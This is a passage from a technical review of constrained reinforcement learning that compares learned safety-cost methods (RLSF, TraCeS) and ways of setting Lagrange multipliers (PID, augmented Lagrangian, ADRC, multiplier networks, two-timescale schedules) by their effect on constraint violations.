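Gelo and colleagues tested the method on highway driving and on a robot arm that has to avoid a hazard, using 5,000 recorded episodes for each task. The method reduced violations roughly fivefold without a statistically significant loss of reward, although a test on a handful of training runs could easily miss a moderate loss. On the highway, a critic trained on the original costs predicted almost no cost even when the car was dangerously close to others, while the predictions of a critic trained on redistributed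 costs rose gradually as the car approached traffic. Both critics used the same learning algorithm and the same fixed set of episodes, so a safer policy could not reduce the number of dangerous examples. The comparison is therefore good evidence that late costs can cause violations without any forgetting, though part of the gain may come from the stricter discounted problem. It provides little evidence about rare costs, because the recorded policies ignored safety and collided often.

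Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, collect labels during training instead. Their method, RLSF, divides an episode into segments, and an evaluator marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. RLSF then gives each step the label of its segment and trains a classifier on these labels, some of which are wrong. A state gets a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. This avoids the natural model, which multiplies the safety probabilities of all steps in a segment and gives a tiny product for long segments (about 0.00004 for 1,000 steps at 0.99 each).

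Given enough feedback, this rule identifies every unsafe state, since none can appear in a segment marked safe. It also penalizes harmless states that usually appear in the same segments as unsafe ones. Its cost estimates are therefore either correct or too high, whereas Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues found that cost critics underestimate costs. Only single-step segments are certain to remove the error.

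Chirra and colleagues simulated the evaluator with the true cost function. On seven of eleven tasks, RLSF came within about 80 percent of the performance of the best PPO-Lagrangian run with known costs. The evaluator sees only episodes with enough unfamiliar states, about 1,950 episodes in one comparison. But in the tasks with small obstacles, where contact is very brief, segments were one step long, so the evaluator had to judge every step of the episodes it saw. RLSF saved the least labeling in the tasks where unsafe moments were hardest to find. It also requires a known cost limit and an evaluator who is available between rounds of training.

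*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) removes the need to know the limit. A labeler reports only whether an episode has become unacceptable by a given step. The label must be monotone, meaning that later good behavior cannot undo a violation. A limit on total collisions meets this condition, but a limit on average speed does not, because an agent that starts too fast can slow down. A recurrent network outputs a factor between 0 and 1 for each step, and the product of the factors so far is the predicted probability that no violation has occurred yet. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. If a step lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.45, its factor is 0.5 and its cost is 0.69. A step that leaves the probability unchanged has a cost of 0.

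Because logarithms turn the product into a sum, any standard constrained method can use these costs. Low and colleagues use PPO-Lagrangian and aim for 90 percent acceptable episodes, which corresponds to a cost limit of −log 0.9, about 0.105. This limit is stricter than the 90 percent target. If nine episodes are certainly acceptable and the tenth has a predicted probability of 0.01 of being acceptable, the average probability is just above 0.9, but the average cost is 0.46, more than four times the limit. The policy and the cost critic also receive the network's summary of the episode so far, to account for the dependence on history. The network retrains on stored labels along with new ones to prevent forgetting.

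TraCeS kept the average cost within the hidden limit of 25 in all twelve test tasks, but in the main experiments the labeler gave a label every 20 steps, or every five in the shorter tasks. In something close to a controlled test of label density, Low and colleagues also varied this interval, with 1,000 labeled episodes per run. Going from 20 to 100 steps between labels raised the average cost from 18.0 to 26.3 for a simulated hopping robot and from 22.6 to 28.0 for a walking one. For a four-legged robot, the cost fell slightly, from 16.3 to 14.0. With a single label at the end of each of 5,000 episodes, the average cost exceeded the limit in two of four tasks and reached 50.8 in one of them. Results varied widely between runs, but sparse labels can lead to violations in some tasks.

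In a small test, a human labeled 100 episodes per run to teach a simulated robot to stay upright for 150 steps. TraCeS succeeded in 67 percent of its 30 test episodes and RLSF in 50 percent of its 30, a difference of only five episodes.

PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true cost of every step, exceeded the limit on five of the same twelve tasks. Part of the difference from TraCeS probably comes from the two methods' targets, since requiring 90 percent of episodes to stay under 25 is usually stricter than requiring an average of 25. TraCeS also earned less reward on most of the tasks. But missing labels cannot explain PPO-Lagrangian's violations, which Low and colleagues attribute to the known tendency of Lagrangian methods to oscillate around the limit.

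## The view that the multiplier reacts too late

An algorithm that measures every cost correctly can still break the limit if it raises the penalty too late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) argued in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the ordinary multiplier update makes this delay unavoidable. The multiplier λ sums past violations, as any integral controller does, so it responds only gradually to a new one and tends to overshoot. In most Safety Gym tasks, Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate around the limit, or overshoot it and settle slowly. Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now include their account.

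### A toy model

A model with one variable is enough to show the effect. Let x be the excess cost, J_C − d, and suppose that a policy with excess x earns a reward of bx − μx²/2 more than a policy exactly at the limit. Here b is the reward gained per unit of extra cost at the limit, and μ is the rate at which that gain shrinks as cost rises. If the policy follows the gradient of reward minus λx, and the multiplier sums the excess, then

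x' = b − μx − λ,

λ' = αx,

where a prime means the rate of change during training and α plays the part of the step size η. The model contains no estimation error, since both updates use the true cost. Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

x'' + μx' + αx = 0.

A weight on a spring follows the same equation, with α as the spring's stiffness and μ as the friction. The system comes to rest at x = 0 and λ = b. It oscillates on the way there if α > μ²/4.

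With μ = 1 and b = 1, the excess would settle at 1 without any penalty. In both cases below, the cost starts at the limit and λ starts at 0. With α = 1, the excess peaks at 0.55 and returns to zero at time 3.6. Because λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, it peaks at that same time, at 1.16 instead of the required 1. It then pushes the cost 0.09 below the limit, which wastes reward. With α = 0.04, the excess does not oscillate, but it peaks at 0.90 and stays above 0.1 until time 57.

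In a steady oscillation, λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues observed this delay in a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, and they regard it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller. On its own, the delay is weak evidence about what causes the oscillation, because the running sum of any regular oscillation trails it by a quarter of a cycle. A critic that periodically forgot about dangerous states and relearned them would produce the same delay.

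Changing the step size is a better test. When friction is low, one cycle in the toy model takes about 2π/√α, so a tenfold larger step size should make cycles about a third as long. If forgetting caused the cycles, there would be no obvious reason for them to shorten like this. Stooke and colleagues found that the cycles became shorter and smaller as they raised the step size, although they did not check the cycle lengths against a formula.

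### How much violation a multiplier needs

The real update also puts a simple limit on how safe training can be. Since taking the maximum with zero can only raise λ,

λ_(k+1) ≥ λ_k + η(J_C,k − d)

in every round k. Adding up K rounds and rearranging gives

Σ(J_C,k − d) ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/η.

The left side is the net excess, in which rounds below the limit offset rounds above it. The two sides are equal if λ is never clipped at zero. In particular, the net excess since λ was last zero equals the current λ divided by η. Raising λ from 0 to 1 therefore requires a net excess of 100 at η = 0.01 and 1,000 at η = 0.001.

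Ray and colleagues run thirty episodes per round, so a net excess of 100 means 3,000 unsafe steps beyond the allowance. If a net excess of 1,000 is spread over the roughly 330 rounds of a full run, the average cost is 28 against a limit of 25. A perfect cost critic would not change this arithmetic, though it could change how large λ has to become.

Multiplying all rewards by ten also requires a λ ten times as large, and so ten times the net excess at the same step size, even though the best policy is unchanged. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, which keeps the required λ near 1. They tested this on a simple navigation task with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Training differed greatly across the three scales without the rescaling but was almost identical with it.

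No net excess is needed to raise λ if it starts at its final value. But nobody knows that value in advance, and it can change as the agent gets better at earning reward.

### Reacting to the present cost

Stooke and colleagues' remedy makes λ depend on the current excess as well as the accumulated one. In the toy model this proportional term changes the multiplier's equation to λ' = αx + βx', and the system becomes

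x'' + (μ + β)x' + αx = 0.

The new term acts as extra friction. With α = 1, setting β = 1 is just enough to stop the oscillation.

| α | β | Highest excess | Time until excess stays below 0.1 | Net excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.90 | 57 | 25 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.48 | 81 | 25 |

The proportional term lowers the peak but leaves the net excess at b/α. Once the cost returns to the limit, the proportional term is zero, so the accumulated part alone must reach the required λ = b, which takes a net excess of b/α. For the slow multiplier, the proportional term nearly halves the peak but makes the violation last longer. For the fast one, it also removes the extra violation caused by oscillation, so the total violation, counting only the time above the limit, falls from 1.2 to 1.0. Reducing the net excess requires a larger α, and proportional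 control helps by making a larger α usable.

A derivative term adds γx' to λ, so the penalty rises while the cost is still climbing, even below the limit. The toy equation becomes (1 + γ)x'' + μx' + αx = 0, which describes a heavier weight on the same spring. With α = 1 and γ = 1, the peak falls from 0.55 to 0.45, but the oscillation takes longer to die out. Stooke and colleagues warn that this term can cause instability. Their algorithm applies it only when cost rises, so it does not slow a decrease in cost.

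The complete PID rule, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − J_prev)),

where Δ = J_C − d, J_prev is an earlier cost, and I is the accumulated excess, which cannot go below zero. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 35 to 45, and I is now 120. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, the three terms are 2, 1.2 and 1, so λ is 4.2. If the cost drops to 25 in the next round, λ falls straight back to 1.2. An integral controller would have stayed at 1.2 throughout.

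Such a quick response requires a reliable measurement of the current cost. In the earlier example of rare collisions, most batches contain no collisions, and the proportional term would lower the penalty after each of those batches. Stooke and colleagues smooth the cost with a moving average that gives 95 percent of the weight to its previous value. This reduces noise but brings back some delay, because the smoothed cost is on average about 19 rounds old. They also compute the derivative over 15 rounds. These delays were tolerable because their runs lasted about 3,000 rounds. In a run of 330 rounds, the delay from the same smoothing would take up a noticeable part of training.

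### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues added their rule to PPO and compared it with the ordinary update in four tasks, using a point robot, a car and a four-legged robot with twelve joints. With K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, the four-legged robot's cost in the button task oscillated at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Setting K_P = 1 damped the oscillation at all four limits.

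They then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs for each setting. They measured violation by summing the excess over the limit across all rounds, counting rounds below the limit as zero. Proportional control reduced this total in all four tasks as long as K_I was below 0.1. In the task where the four-legged robot had to reach goals among many hazards, proportional control also gave combinations of high reward and low violation that the ordinary update did not achieve at any setting. These were the best Safety Gym results at the time.

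Raising K_I alone also removed the visible oscillation, but the agent then earned less reward. In the button task with a limit of 200, an integral controller with K_I = 0.1 kept costs under control, but the penalty jumped between its extremes. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the penalty stayed fairly steady, and the agent could keep learning from reward in every round. The toy model with α = 100 behaves like the integral controller with the higher K_I. The excess never rises above 0.09, but λ climbs to 1.85 and then drops to 0.27.

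The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button task. In two other tasks, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 and from 50 to 100. With the derivative term, cost rose towards the new limit more gradually, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

The comparison is good evidence that multiplier lag contributes to violations, because both versions trained the same kind of critic and differed only in how they set λ. The sweep over K_I also makes it unlikely that the ordinary update did worse only because its step size was badly chosen. But Stooke and colleagues did not measure the critics' errors, so their results cannot show how much of the remaining violation was due to lag. Gao and colleagues later found that cost critics trained with a PID multiplier still underestimated cost. Some of the clearest plots also use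 a limit of 200, which allows a robot to be unsafe in a fifth of its steps, and critic errors could matter more at a limit of 25 or below.

### A quadratic penalty

Augmented Lagrangian methods get an immediate reaction from the policy's objective instead of the multiplier. They subtract a second penalty, (σ/2)(J_C − d)², where σ is a positive penalty factor. The gradient of the two penalties together weights cost by

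λ + σ(J_C − d),

so σ does the same job as β in the toy model. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that the two approaches are equivalent, but only if the policy takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates. PPO takes several. A PID multiplier stays fixed during those steps, while a quadratic penalty weakens as soon as the estimated cost begins to fall.

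*Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to PPO. Its method, APPO, keeps the combined weight on cost at or above zero. With λ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is 3 when cost is 10 above the limit, 1 when it is 10 below, and 0 when it is 20 or more below. The penalty therefore starts to strengthen before the policy reaches the limit.

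Dai and colleagues show that, near the best policy, the violation is about (λ* − λ)/σ, where λ* is the final multiplier. If λ is 1 below λ*, the policy exceeds the limit by about 10 at σ = 0.1 and by about 1 at σ = 1. They also prove that a finite σ is enough for the penalized problem to have the same solutions as the original one, whereas pure penalty methods may need an infinitely strong penalty. Since the required σ is unknown, APPO increases σ whenever a measure of violation exceeds 1/σ.

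In a task where a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, the ordinary multiplier clearly lagged behind the cost, which swung around the cost limit, while APPO's cost settled close to that limit. In the final results on eight tasks, APPO, the ordinary multiplier and the PID multiplier all kept the average cost within the limit on every task, so the results are more useful for comparing reward than safety. With a point robot that had to reach goals, for example, APPO earned a reward of 23.6, compared with 16.2 for the ordinary multiplier and 11.3 for PID.

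In APPO's published pseudocode, σ is also the multiplier's step size. Increasing it therefore both adds friction and speeds up the multiplier, and according to the accounting bound, the faster multiplier alone should reduce the net excess. Separating the two effects would require changing the penalty while holding the multiplier's step size fixed throughout training. Wu and colleagues' CAL also uses an augmented Lagrangian, but combines it with a pessimistic cost critic.

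*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the multiplier with a penalty that depends only on the distance to the limit. When a policy is s units below the limit, the penalty weights cost by 1/(τs), where τ is a constant, up to a maximum weight of τ. With τ = 5, the weight is 0.2 at a distance of 1 and reaches 5 at a distance of 0.04. Because the weight doesn't have to accumulate, the penalty can act before the first violation. However, a policy can remain above the limit if bringing it back down would take a weight greater than τ.

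Yang and colleagues motivate this by arguing that Lagrangian methods apply no penalty until a policy crosses the limit. This is true only until the first violation. After that, λ can stay positive while the policy is safe. They also state that the ordinary method's total violation exceeds theirs by an amount that grows without bound. If λ stays bounded, the accounting bound rules this out for net excess, so any such gap would have to come from continued oscillation.

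### A moving target and an estimated disturbance

PID multipliers have three settings to tune. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that settings that suit one task often fail on another. They borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything that changes the cost unpredictably as one unknown disturbance. A small calculation called an observer estimates this disturbance from the cost, its rate of change and the current multiplier, and the controller then acts to counteract it.

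The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the limit. If training starts with a steady cost of 60, the limit is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1, the target is about 51 after ten units of time, 32 after thirty and 26 after fifty. This avoids a sudden jump in λ but deliberately allows violations early in training. If training starts below the limit, the target rises towards it, and until it gets there the method restrains costs that the limit would allow.

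Substituting the observer into the control law gives a PID rule again, apart from the moving target and a small correction for its curvature. Its proportional, integral and derivative gains are

k_p + ωk_d, ωk_p and k_d + ω,

where k_p and k_d are fixed settings and ω is the speed of the observer. The algorithm adjusts ω during training to keep it above an estimated stability threshold. With the default settings k_p = 0.1 and k_d = 0.01, an ω of 1 would give gains of 0.11, 0.1 and 1.01. The PID baseline in the experiments had fixed gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. ADRC could therefore have had ten times the baseline's integral gain, which by the accounting bound would allow a much smaller net excess.

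Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem that, for a fast enough observer, errors in estimating the disturbance are smaller than those of the integral term alone and have a smaller phase lag. The proof does not establish the claim about phase lag. For a disturbance of frequency f, it derives an error proportional to s/(s + ω), where s = if and ω is the observer's speed. The phase of this expression is 90° − arctan(f/ω), but the proof uses arctan(f/ω). When f is a tenth of ω, the correct phase is 84°, while the proof's formula gives 6°. Even a corrected theorem would compare the observer only with the integral term, so it could not show that ADRC beats a well-tuned PID multiplier.

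The paper's headline result is a cut of up to 74 percent in the violation rate, the share of training episodes that exceed the limit. It comes from a test of different settings on a task where a race car drives to a series of goals. The rate was 79.3 percent with PID and 20.4 percent with the best ADRC setting. The paper's fuller table lists the 20.4 percent figure under a different algorithm and task, so the comparison may contain an error. Averaged over five runs with PPO, the rates on the race-car task were 72.3 percent for PID and 47.1 percent for ADRC, a cut of 35 percent. ADRC's average cost was still 30.1, above the limit of 25.

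When Zhang and colleagues removed either the moving target or the adaptive ω, the violation rate in one set of race-car runs rose from 33 percent to 54 percent in one case and 65 percent in the other. Both parts seem to help, although two published tables differ on which removal produced which figure. The PID baseline used the same gains throughout. A search over its gains, like Stooke and colleagues' sweep, would show whether ADRC has any benefit beyond providing better gains.

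ADRC also tends to leave more of the cost allowance unused. In a task where a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, switching from PID to ADRC under PPO lowered the average training cost from 23.9 to 17.4 and the reward from 1,366 to 1,156. A PID multiplier with a target of 17 would probably also have exceeded the allowance of 25 less often. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from steadier control and how much from a larger safety margin.

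The most informative results for the dispute over causes come from a task where a car presses buttons. With PPO, the violation rate was 90 percent with the ordinary multiplier, 85 percent with PID and 50 percent with ADRC. With the off-policy algorithms DDPG and TD3, it was about 99 percent or higher for all three multiplier methods. A quicker multiplier helped PPO but made almost no difference to DDPG and TD3, so lag is unlikely to be the main cause of the off-policy violations. Biased critics are an obvious possible cause, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure critic bias, and slow policy learning could produce the same pattern.

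### A multiplier for every state

A single λ limits average cost, so it can still permit serious danger in a few states. Some methods therefore limit future cost separately in every state and train a neural network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each one. This makes lag more of a problem. If every state had an independent multiplier, the accounting bound would apply to each, so a thousand dangerous states would each have to accumulate their own violation. A network can generalize from one state to similar ones, which reduces the lag but can also penalize the wrong states.

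In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this goes wrong. A penalty learned near a hazard can spread to safe states nearby. And once the policy avoids a hazard, training on other states can erase the penalty there, much as Lipton and colleagues' agents lost what they had learned about danger. They also point out that the usual gradient update changes the network's weights, so λ(s) can change differently from how the violation in state s requires.

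Their method, ALaM, first calculates the multiplier that each state should have next,

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where F(s) is the predicted future cost from state s and ρ is a penalty factor. It then trains the network to reproduce these values. A quadratic penalty with the same factor ρ gives the policy an immediate reaction, while the multiplier network updates only once every 200 policy steps. Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge. But the proof assumes that every round finds the best policy exactly, and that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy, conditions that neural-network policies do not generally meet.

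ALaM combined with SAC achieved the best overall balance of reward and cost on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs on each. It also trained much more steadily than an earlier multiplier network. SAC with a PID multiplier also oscillated less than SAC with an ordinary one, but often earned less reward. Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite independent tests in which PID often failed to beat the ordinary update.

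Replacing ALaM's training targets with the usual gradient update increased oscillation, which is direct evidence that how a multiplier network learns affects stability. The paper does not test ALaM without its quadratic penalty, so the penalty's effect on lag is unknown. ALaM also uses the higher of two cost critics' predictions. Because F(s) sets both the multiplier and the penalty, some of ALaM's advantage over the other methods could come from this pessimistic cost estimate.

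## The view that step sizes must keep the multiplier slower than the policy

The classical convergence proofs apply only when the multiplier λ changes slowly enough for the policy to adapt to each new value. This may be why ALaM updates its multiplier network only once every 200 policy steps, a choice that seems odd if slow multipliers cause violations. On this view, costs overshoot the limit and oscillate around it because the multiplier changes too fast for the policy to adapt.

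Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic ... Algorithms*, credit the first such algorithm for constrained problems to Vivek Borkar, who proved in 2005 that it converges on problems small enough to list every state in a table. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the same reasoning to RCPO, a method they tested with neural networks.

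### Why a slow multiplier helps

Suppose λ stays almost constant while the policy trains. The policy then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. Under ideal conditions it approaches a policy π_λ that maximizes L(π, λ). The value of L at that policy defines the dual function,

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

Wherever the dual function D has a slope, the slope is d − J_C(π_λ), so the usual update, λ + η(J_C − d), moves λ downhill on D. D is always convex because it is the maximum of straight lines in λ. Small downhill steps therefore lead to its minimum λ*, even if the relation between the policy and its costs is complicated.

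In the toy model of the previous section, the excess cost settles at x = (b − λ)/μ if λ stays fixed. The dual function is (b − λ)²/(2μ), which has a single minimum at λ = b. If the policy always settles before λ changes again, λ approaches b without overshooting.

Tessler and colleagues' proof has two matching steps. The first treats λ as constant and shows that the noisy policy updates come to follow a smooth path to a resting point. The second assumes that the policy is already at the resting point for the current λ and follows the multiplier. Write a_k for the policy's step size at update k and η_k for the multiplier's. The proof requires

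Σ a_k = Σ η_k = ∞,

Σ (a_k² + η_k²) < ∞,

η_k / a_k → 0.

The first condition ensures that the steps never become too small to reach a distant solution. The second makes the noise die out, since each update adds variance proportional to its squared step size. The third separates the timescales, and a schedule that meets it is called a two-timescale schedule.

Policy steps of k^(−0.6) and multiplier steps of k^(−0.9) meet all three conditions. The sum of k^(−p) over all k is infinite if p is at most 1 and finite if p is greater than 1. Both step sizes therefore have infinite sums, and their squares, k^(−1.2) and k^(−1.8), have finite sums. The ratio of the multiplier step to the policy step is k^(−0.3), which goes to zero as k grows. It is about 0.13 at k = 1,000 and 0.016 at k = 1,000,000.

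This separation develops slowly. With one update of each kind per round, the ratio would still be 0.18 after the roughly 330 rounds of Ray and colleagues' runs. The total distance the multiplier can move also grows slowly. If the excess cost were always 1, λ would rise by about 8.4 in the first 330 rounds and by only 30 in the first million.

The third condition holds regardless of the units of cost. Multiplying every cost and the limit by 100 makes each multiplier step 100 times larger, but the ratio still tends to zero. In a finite run the units matter, so comparing the two learning rates is not enough to tell whether λ is slow enough.

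### A third timescale for the critic

Policy updates depend on the critic's estimates, which take time to adjust to each new policy. RCPO's proof therefore uses three timescales, with the critic fastest, the policy in the middle and λ slowest. This separation lets the proof treat the policy and λ as constant while the critic updates, and the critic as already converged when the policy updates.

With steps of the form k^(−p), the exponents for the critic, policy and multiplier must all fit between 0.5 and 1. If the critic used 0.55 and the policy 0.6, the policy's steps would still be half the size of the critic's after a million updates. Exponents of 0.55 for the critic, 0.75 for the policy and 0.95 for the multiplier would space the timescales evenly, and after a million updates each process would take steps about 0.06 times the size of the next faster one's.

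### When the multiplier is too fast

A multiplier that updates too fast responds to the cost of a policy that has not yet adapted to the current penalty. It therefore keeps rising after it has reached a sufficient value, which produces the overshoot and oscillation seen in the toy model.

A critic that learns too slowly to keep up with the policy causes a similar problem, because the policy learns from outdated predictions and λ then responds to that policy's cost. Updating λ more often makes the problem worse, even if each update uses a perfect measurement of the current cost.

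Adding a policy speed p to the toy model shows how much separation is necessary there. The equations become

x' = p(b − μx − λ),

λ' = αx,

and the excess oscillates if α/p > μ²/4. Only the ratio of the two speeds matters. With μ = 1 it must not exceed 0.25, and the schedule above reaches that value after about 100 updates. The ratio does not have to approach zero, because any constant ratio leads to the right solution in this model as long as μ is positive. Breaking the third condition of the proof therefore removes a guarantee without making failure certain.

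In the model, poor timescale separation and multiplier lag are distinct causes of violation. By the accounting bound, raising λ to b requires a net excess of b/α, whatever the policy's speed. Speeding up the policy or slowing the multiplier removes the overshoot, but slowing the multiplier also increases the net excess. Researchers could therefore tell the two causes apart by holding the multiplier's step size fixed and giving the policy more updates per round. Violations from poor separation should shrink, but those needed to build up λ should remain.

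### What the proofs leave open

The classical theorems describe what happens as the number of updates goes to infinity. They do not bound the cost of the policy at round 330 or the total violation before the algorithm converges. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object that such results allow arbitrarily slow convergence, with oscillation and overshoot at any finite time. They add that two-timescale algorithms are hard to tune.

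RCPO's guarantee also assumes that every local minimum of J_C is within the limit. If λ grows without bound, the policy updates eventually do little except reduce cost, and they lead to a local minimum of J_C. Suppose a robot has learned a route with a cost of 40, the limit is 25, and every small change to the route raises the cost. The robot keeps that route however high λ becomes, although a completely different route might be safe. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption the algorithm may settle on a policy that breaks the limit. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only a policy within the limit, which may not be the best one.

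The version with a critic must also assume that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the original limit, because the critic predicts discounted cost while the limit may apply to a different total. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a robot with a limit on average motor torque, which can always meet the limit on either measure by applying no torque. The assumption is less plausible for a robot that can lower its discounted cost by postponing a crash.

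RCPO's experiments are mainly of historical interest. On a small grid, a simulated Mars rover learned faster and more steadily with RCPO than with a Lagrangian method that had no cost critic. Tessler and colleagues also trained six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25 percent. Final torque ranged from 15.2 to 26.7 percent and was slightly over the limit for three robots. The adaptive multiplier was useful because a fixed multiplier of 0.1 held a walking robot to 13.6 percent but left a swimming robot at 32.8 percent.

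These runs did not follow the schedule in the proof. For the robots, the learning rate was 0.0003 for the policy, 0.00015 for the critic and 0.0000005 for λ. The critic's rate was half the policy's, although the proof puts the critic on the fastest timescale. The multiplier's rate was repeatedly multiplied by 1 − 10^(−9), which lowers it by at most 0.1 percent over a run of a million samples. If training continued forever, the multiplier's step sizes would add up to only 500, so they would not meet the first condition. The near-success of these runs is evidence for a slow multiplier in practice, but not for the exact conditions of the theorem.

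### How long convergence takes

Newer proofs bound the amount of data an algorithm needs. Panda and Bhatnagar gave the first such analysis of three-timescale constrained actor-critic methods with an approximate critic, for long-run average costs. The number of samples needed to bring the squared gradient of the Lagrangian below ε grows roughly as ε^(−2.5), so halving ε takes about 5.7 times as much data. An earlier analysis gave the same exponent for an ordinary two-timescale actor-critic method, so adding a slow multiplier did not worsen the known rate.

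*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2025) later reduced the exponent to 2 with an unusual order, in which the policy is fastest, the critic is second and λ is still slowest. The algorithm resembles value iteration, which improves its choice of actions at every step instead of first evaluating a fixed policy. If this order can also converge, the critic does not have to be faster than the policy in every design, although both orders still require a slow multiplier.

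The critic's steps are proportional to (n + 1)^(−ν), where n counts the updates. The policy's steps have the same power multiplied by the square root of ln(n + 1), so the critic becomes slower relative to the policy as training goes on. But the gap widens very slowly. Ignoring constant factors, the critic's step is 0.38 times the policy's after 1,000 updates and 0.27 times after a million. The multiplier's steps shrink much faster, as 1/n at the best settings, so after a million updates its step is about a thousandth of the critic's.

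The best rate requires ν = 0.5. At that value, the squared step sizes of the policy and critic have an infinite sum, which violates the second classical condition. Panda and Bhatnagar state that the classical conditions hold for ν above 0.5. They conclude that their algorithm combines the best rate with stability, but the two guarantees apply to slightly different schedules. A value just above 0.5 would satisfy the classical conditions at a slightly slower rate.

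For safety, the choice of error measure matters more than the exponent. The main theorems in the 2025 paper bound the errors of the policy gradient, the critic and a running average of the Lagrangian, but not the excess over the cost limit. A policy that maximizes reward and ignores safety, for instance, has zero policy gradient at λ = 0. In the paper's Safety Gym tests, all the constrained methods ended within the limit on two of three tasks, but one method with the conventional order exceeded it on the third.

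*Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) continues this line of work. It studies general algorithms whose slow variable must stay within fixed bounds, as λ does when an algorithm keeps it between zero and a maximum. If the step sizes at update n are n^(−2/3) for the fast variable and 1/n for the slow one, the distance between the fast variable and its moving target shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), so cutting that distance to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many updates.

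The proof requires that, for each fixed value of the slow variable, the average update takes the fast variable to a single point from any starting point. A critic can meet this condition in suitable problems. The result does not directly cover deep Lagrangian training with the policy as the fast variable, because a neural-network policy with several local optima does not meet the condition.

### How λ changes the speed of the policy

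Even with constant learning rates, the policy's speed relative to the multiplier can change during training. The policy follows the gradient of J_R − λJ_C, so a larger λ increases the cost term's contribution to each step. A policy learning rate that works well at the start may be too high once λ has grown.

In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) compared two policy learning rates and found that the better one depended on λ. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated car task with a cost limit of 10, holding λ fixed and running each setting five times. At λ = 1, the 0.0006 rate was better, and the policy trained at 0.0003 broke the cost limit. At λ = 5, the 0.0003 rate was better. Because λ was fixed, multiplier lag cannot explain the difference.

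Their remedy starts from a bound on how quickly the Lagrangian's gradient can change as the policy's parameters change. If this bound is L_R for reward and L_C for cost, it is L_R + λL_C for both together. A step that is safe on a gently curved surface can overshoot on a sharply curved one, so the policy's step should shrink as the combined bound grows. Chen and colleagues derive two rules from different error bounds. In practical form, with the settings they used throughout their main experiments, the policy's learning rate is

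0.001/(λ + 3) or 0.015/(λ + 6)².

As λ rises from 1 to 5, the first rule lowers the rate from 0.00025 to 0.000125, the same halving as in the test with fixed multipliers. The second rule lowers it from about 0.00031 to 0.00012. The derivation assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy's parameters and so has a single optimum. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is generally false in reinforcement learning, though it may hold near a local optimum.

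Chen and colleagues compared the adaptive rules with four constant learning rates on four tasks, using a PID multiplier throughout. The adaptive rates did better than every constant rate on two tasks and about as well as the best constant rate on the other two. On the car task, they also scaled each rule and a constant rate by eight factors. Average reward across the eight settings was 514 with constant rates, 529 with the first rule and 531 with the second. Both rules also had higher average cost, at 11.0 for the first and 9.9 for the second, compared with 9.0 for constant rates.

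The mean cost exceeded the limit in three of the eight settings with a constant rate, in four with the first rule and in three with the second. Adapting the policy's speed made reward less sensitive to tuning but did not reduce violations in this test. The PID multiplier may already have removed much of the oscillation that a better ratio of speeds would prevent.

### Convergence without separate timescales

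Other researchers have proved convergence for algorithms that update the policy and λ at the same speed. These proofs concern last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy itself approaches the solution. Many older finite-time guarantees cover only the average over all past policies, which can meet the cost limit even if the last policy breaks it.

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) explains why ordinary updates can circle the solution forever. If one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large, the solution is x = y = 0. At every other point, the combined gradient step is at right angles to the direction of the solution, so each step takes the players slightly farther away. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. The constrained problem has a similar structure, because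 L is linear in both λ and the policy's occupancy measure. In the toy model this corresponds to μ = 0, where no constant ratio of speeds prevents oscillation.

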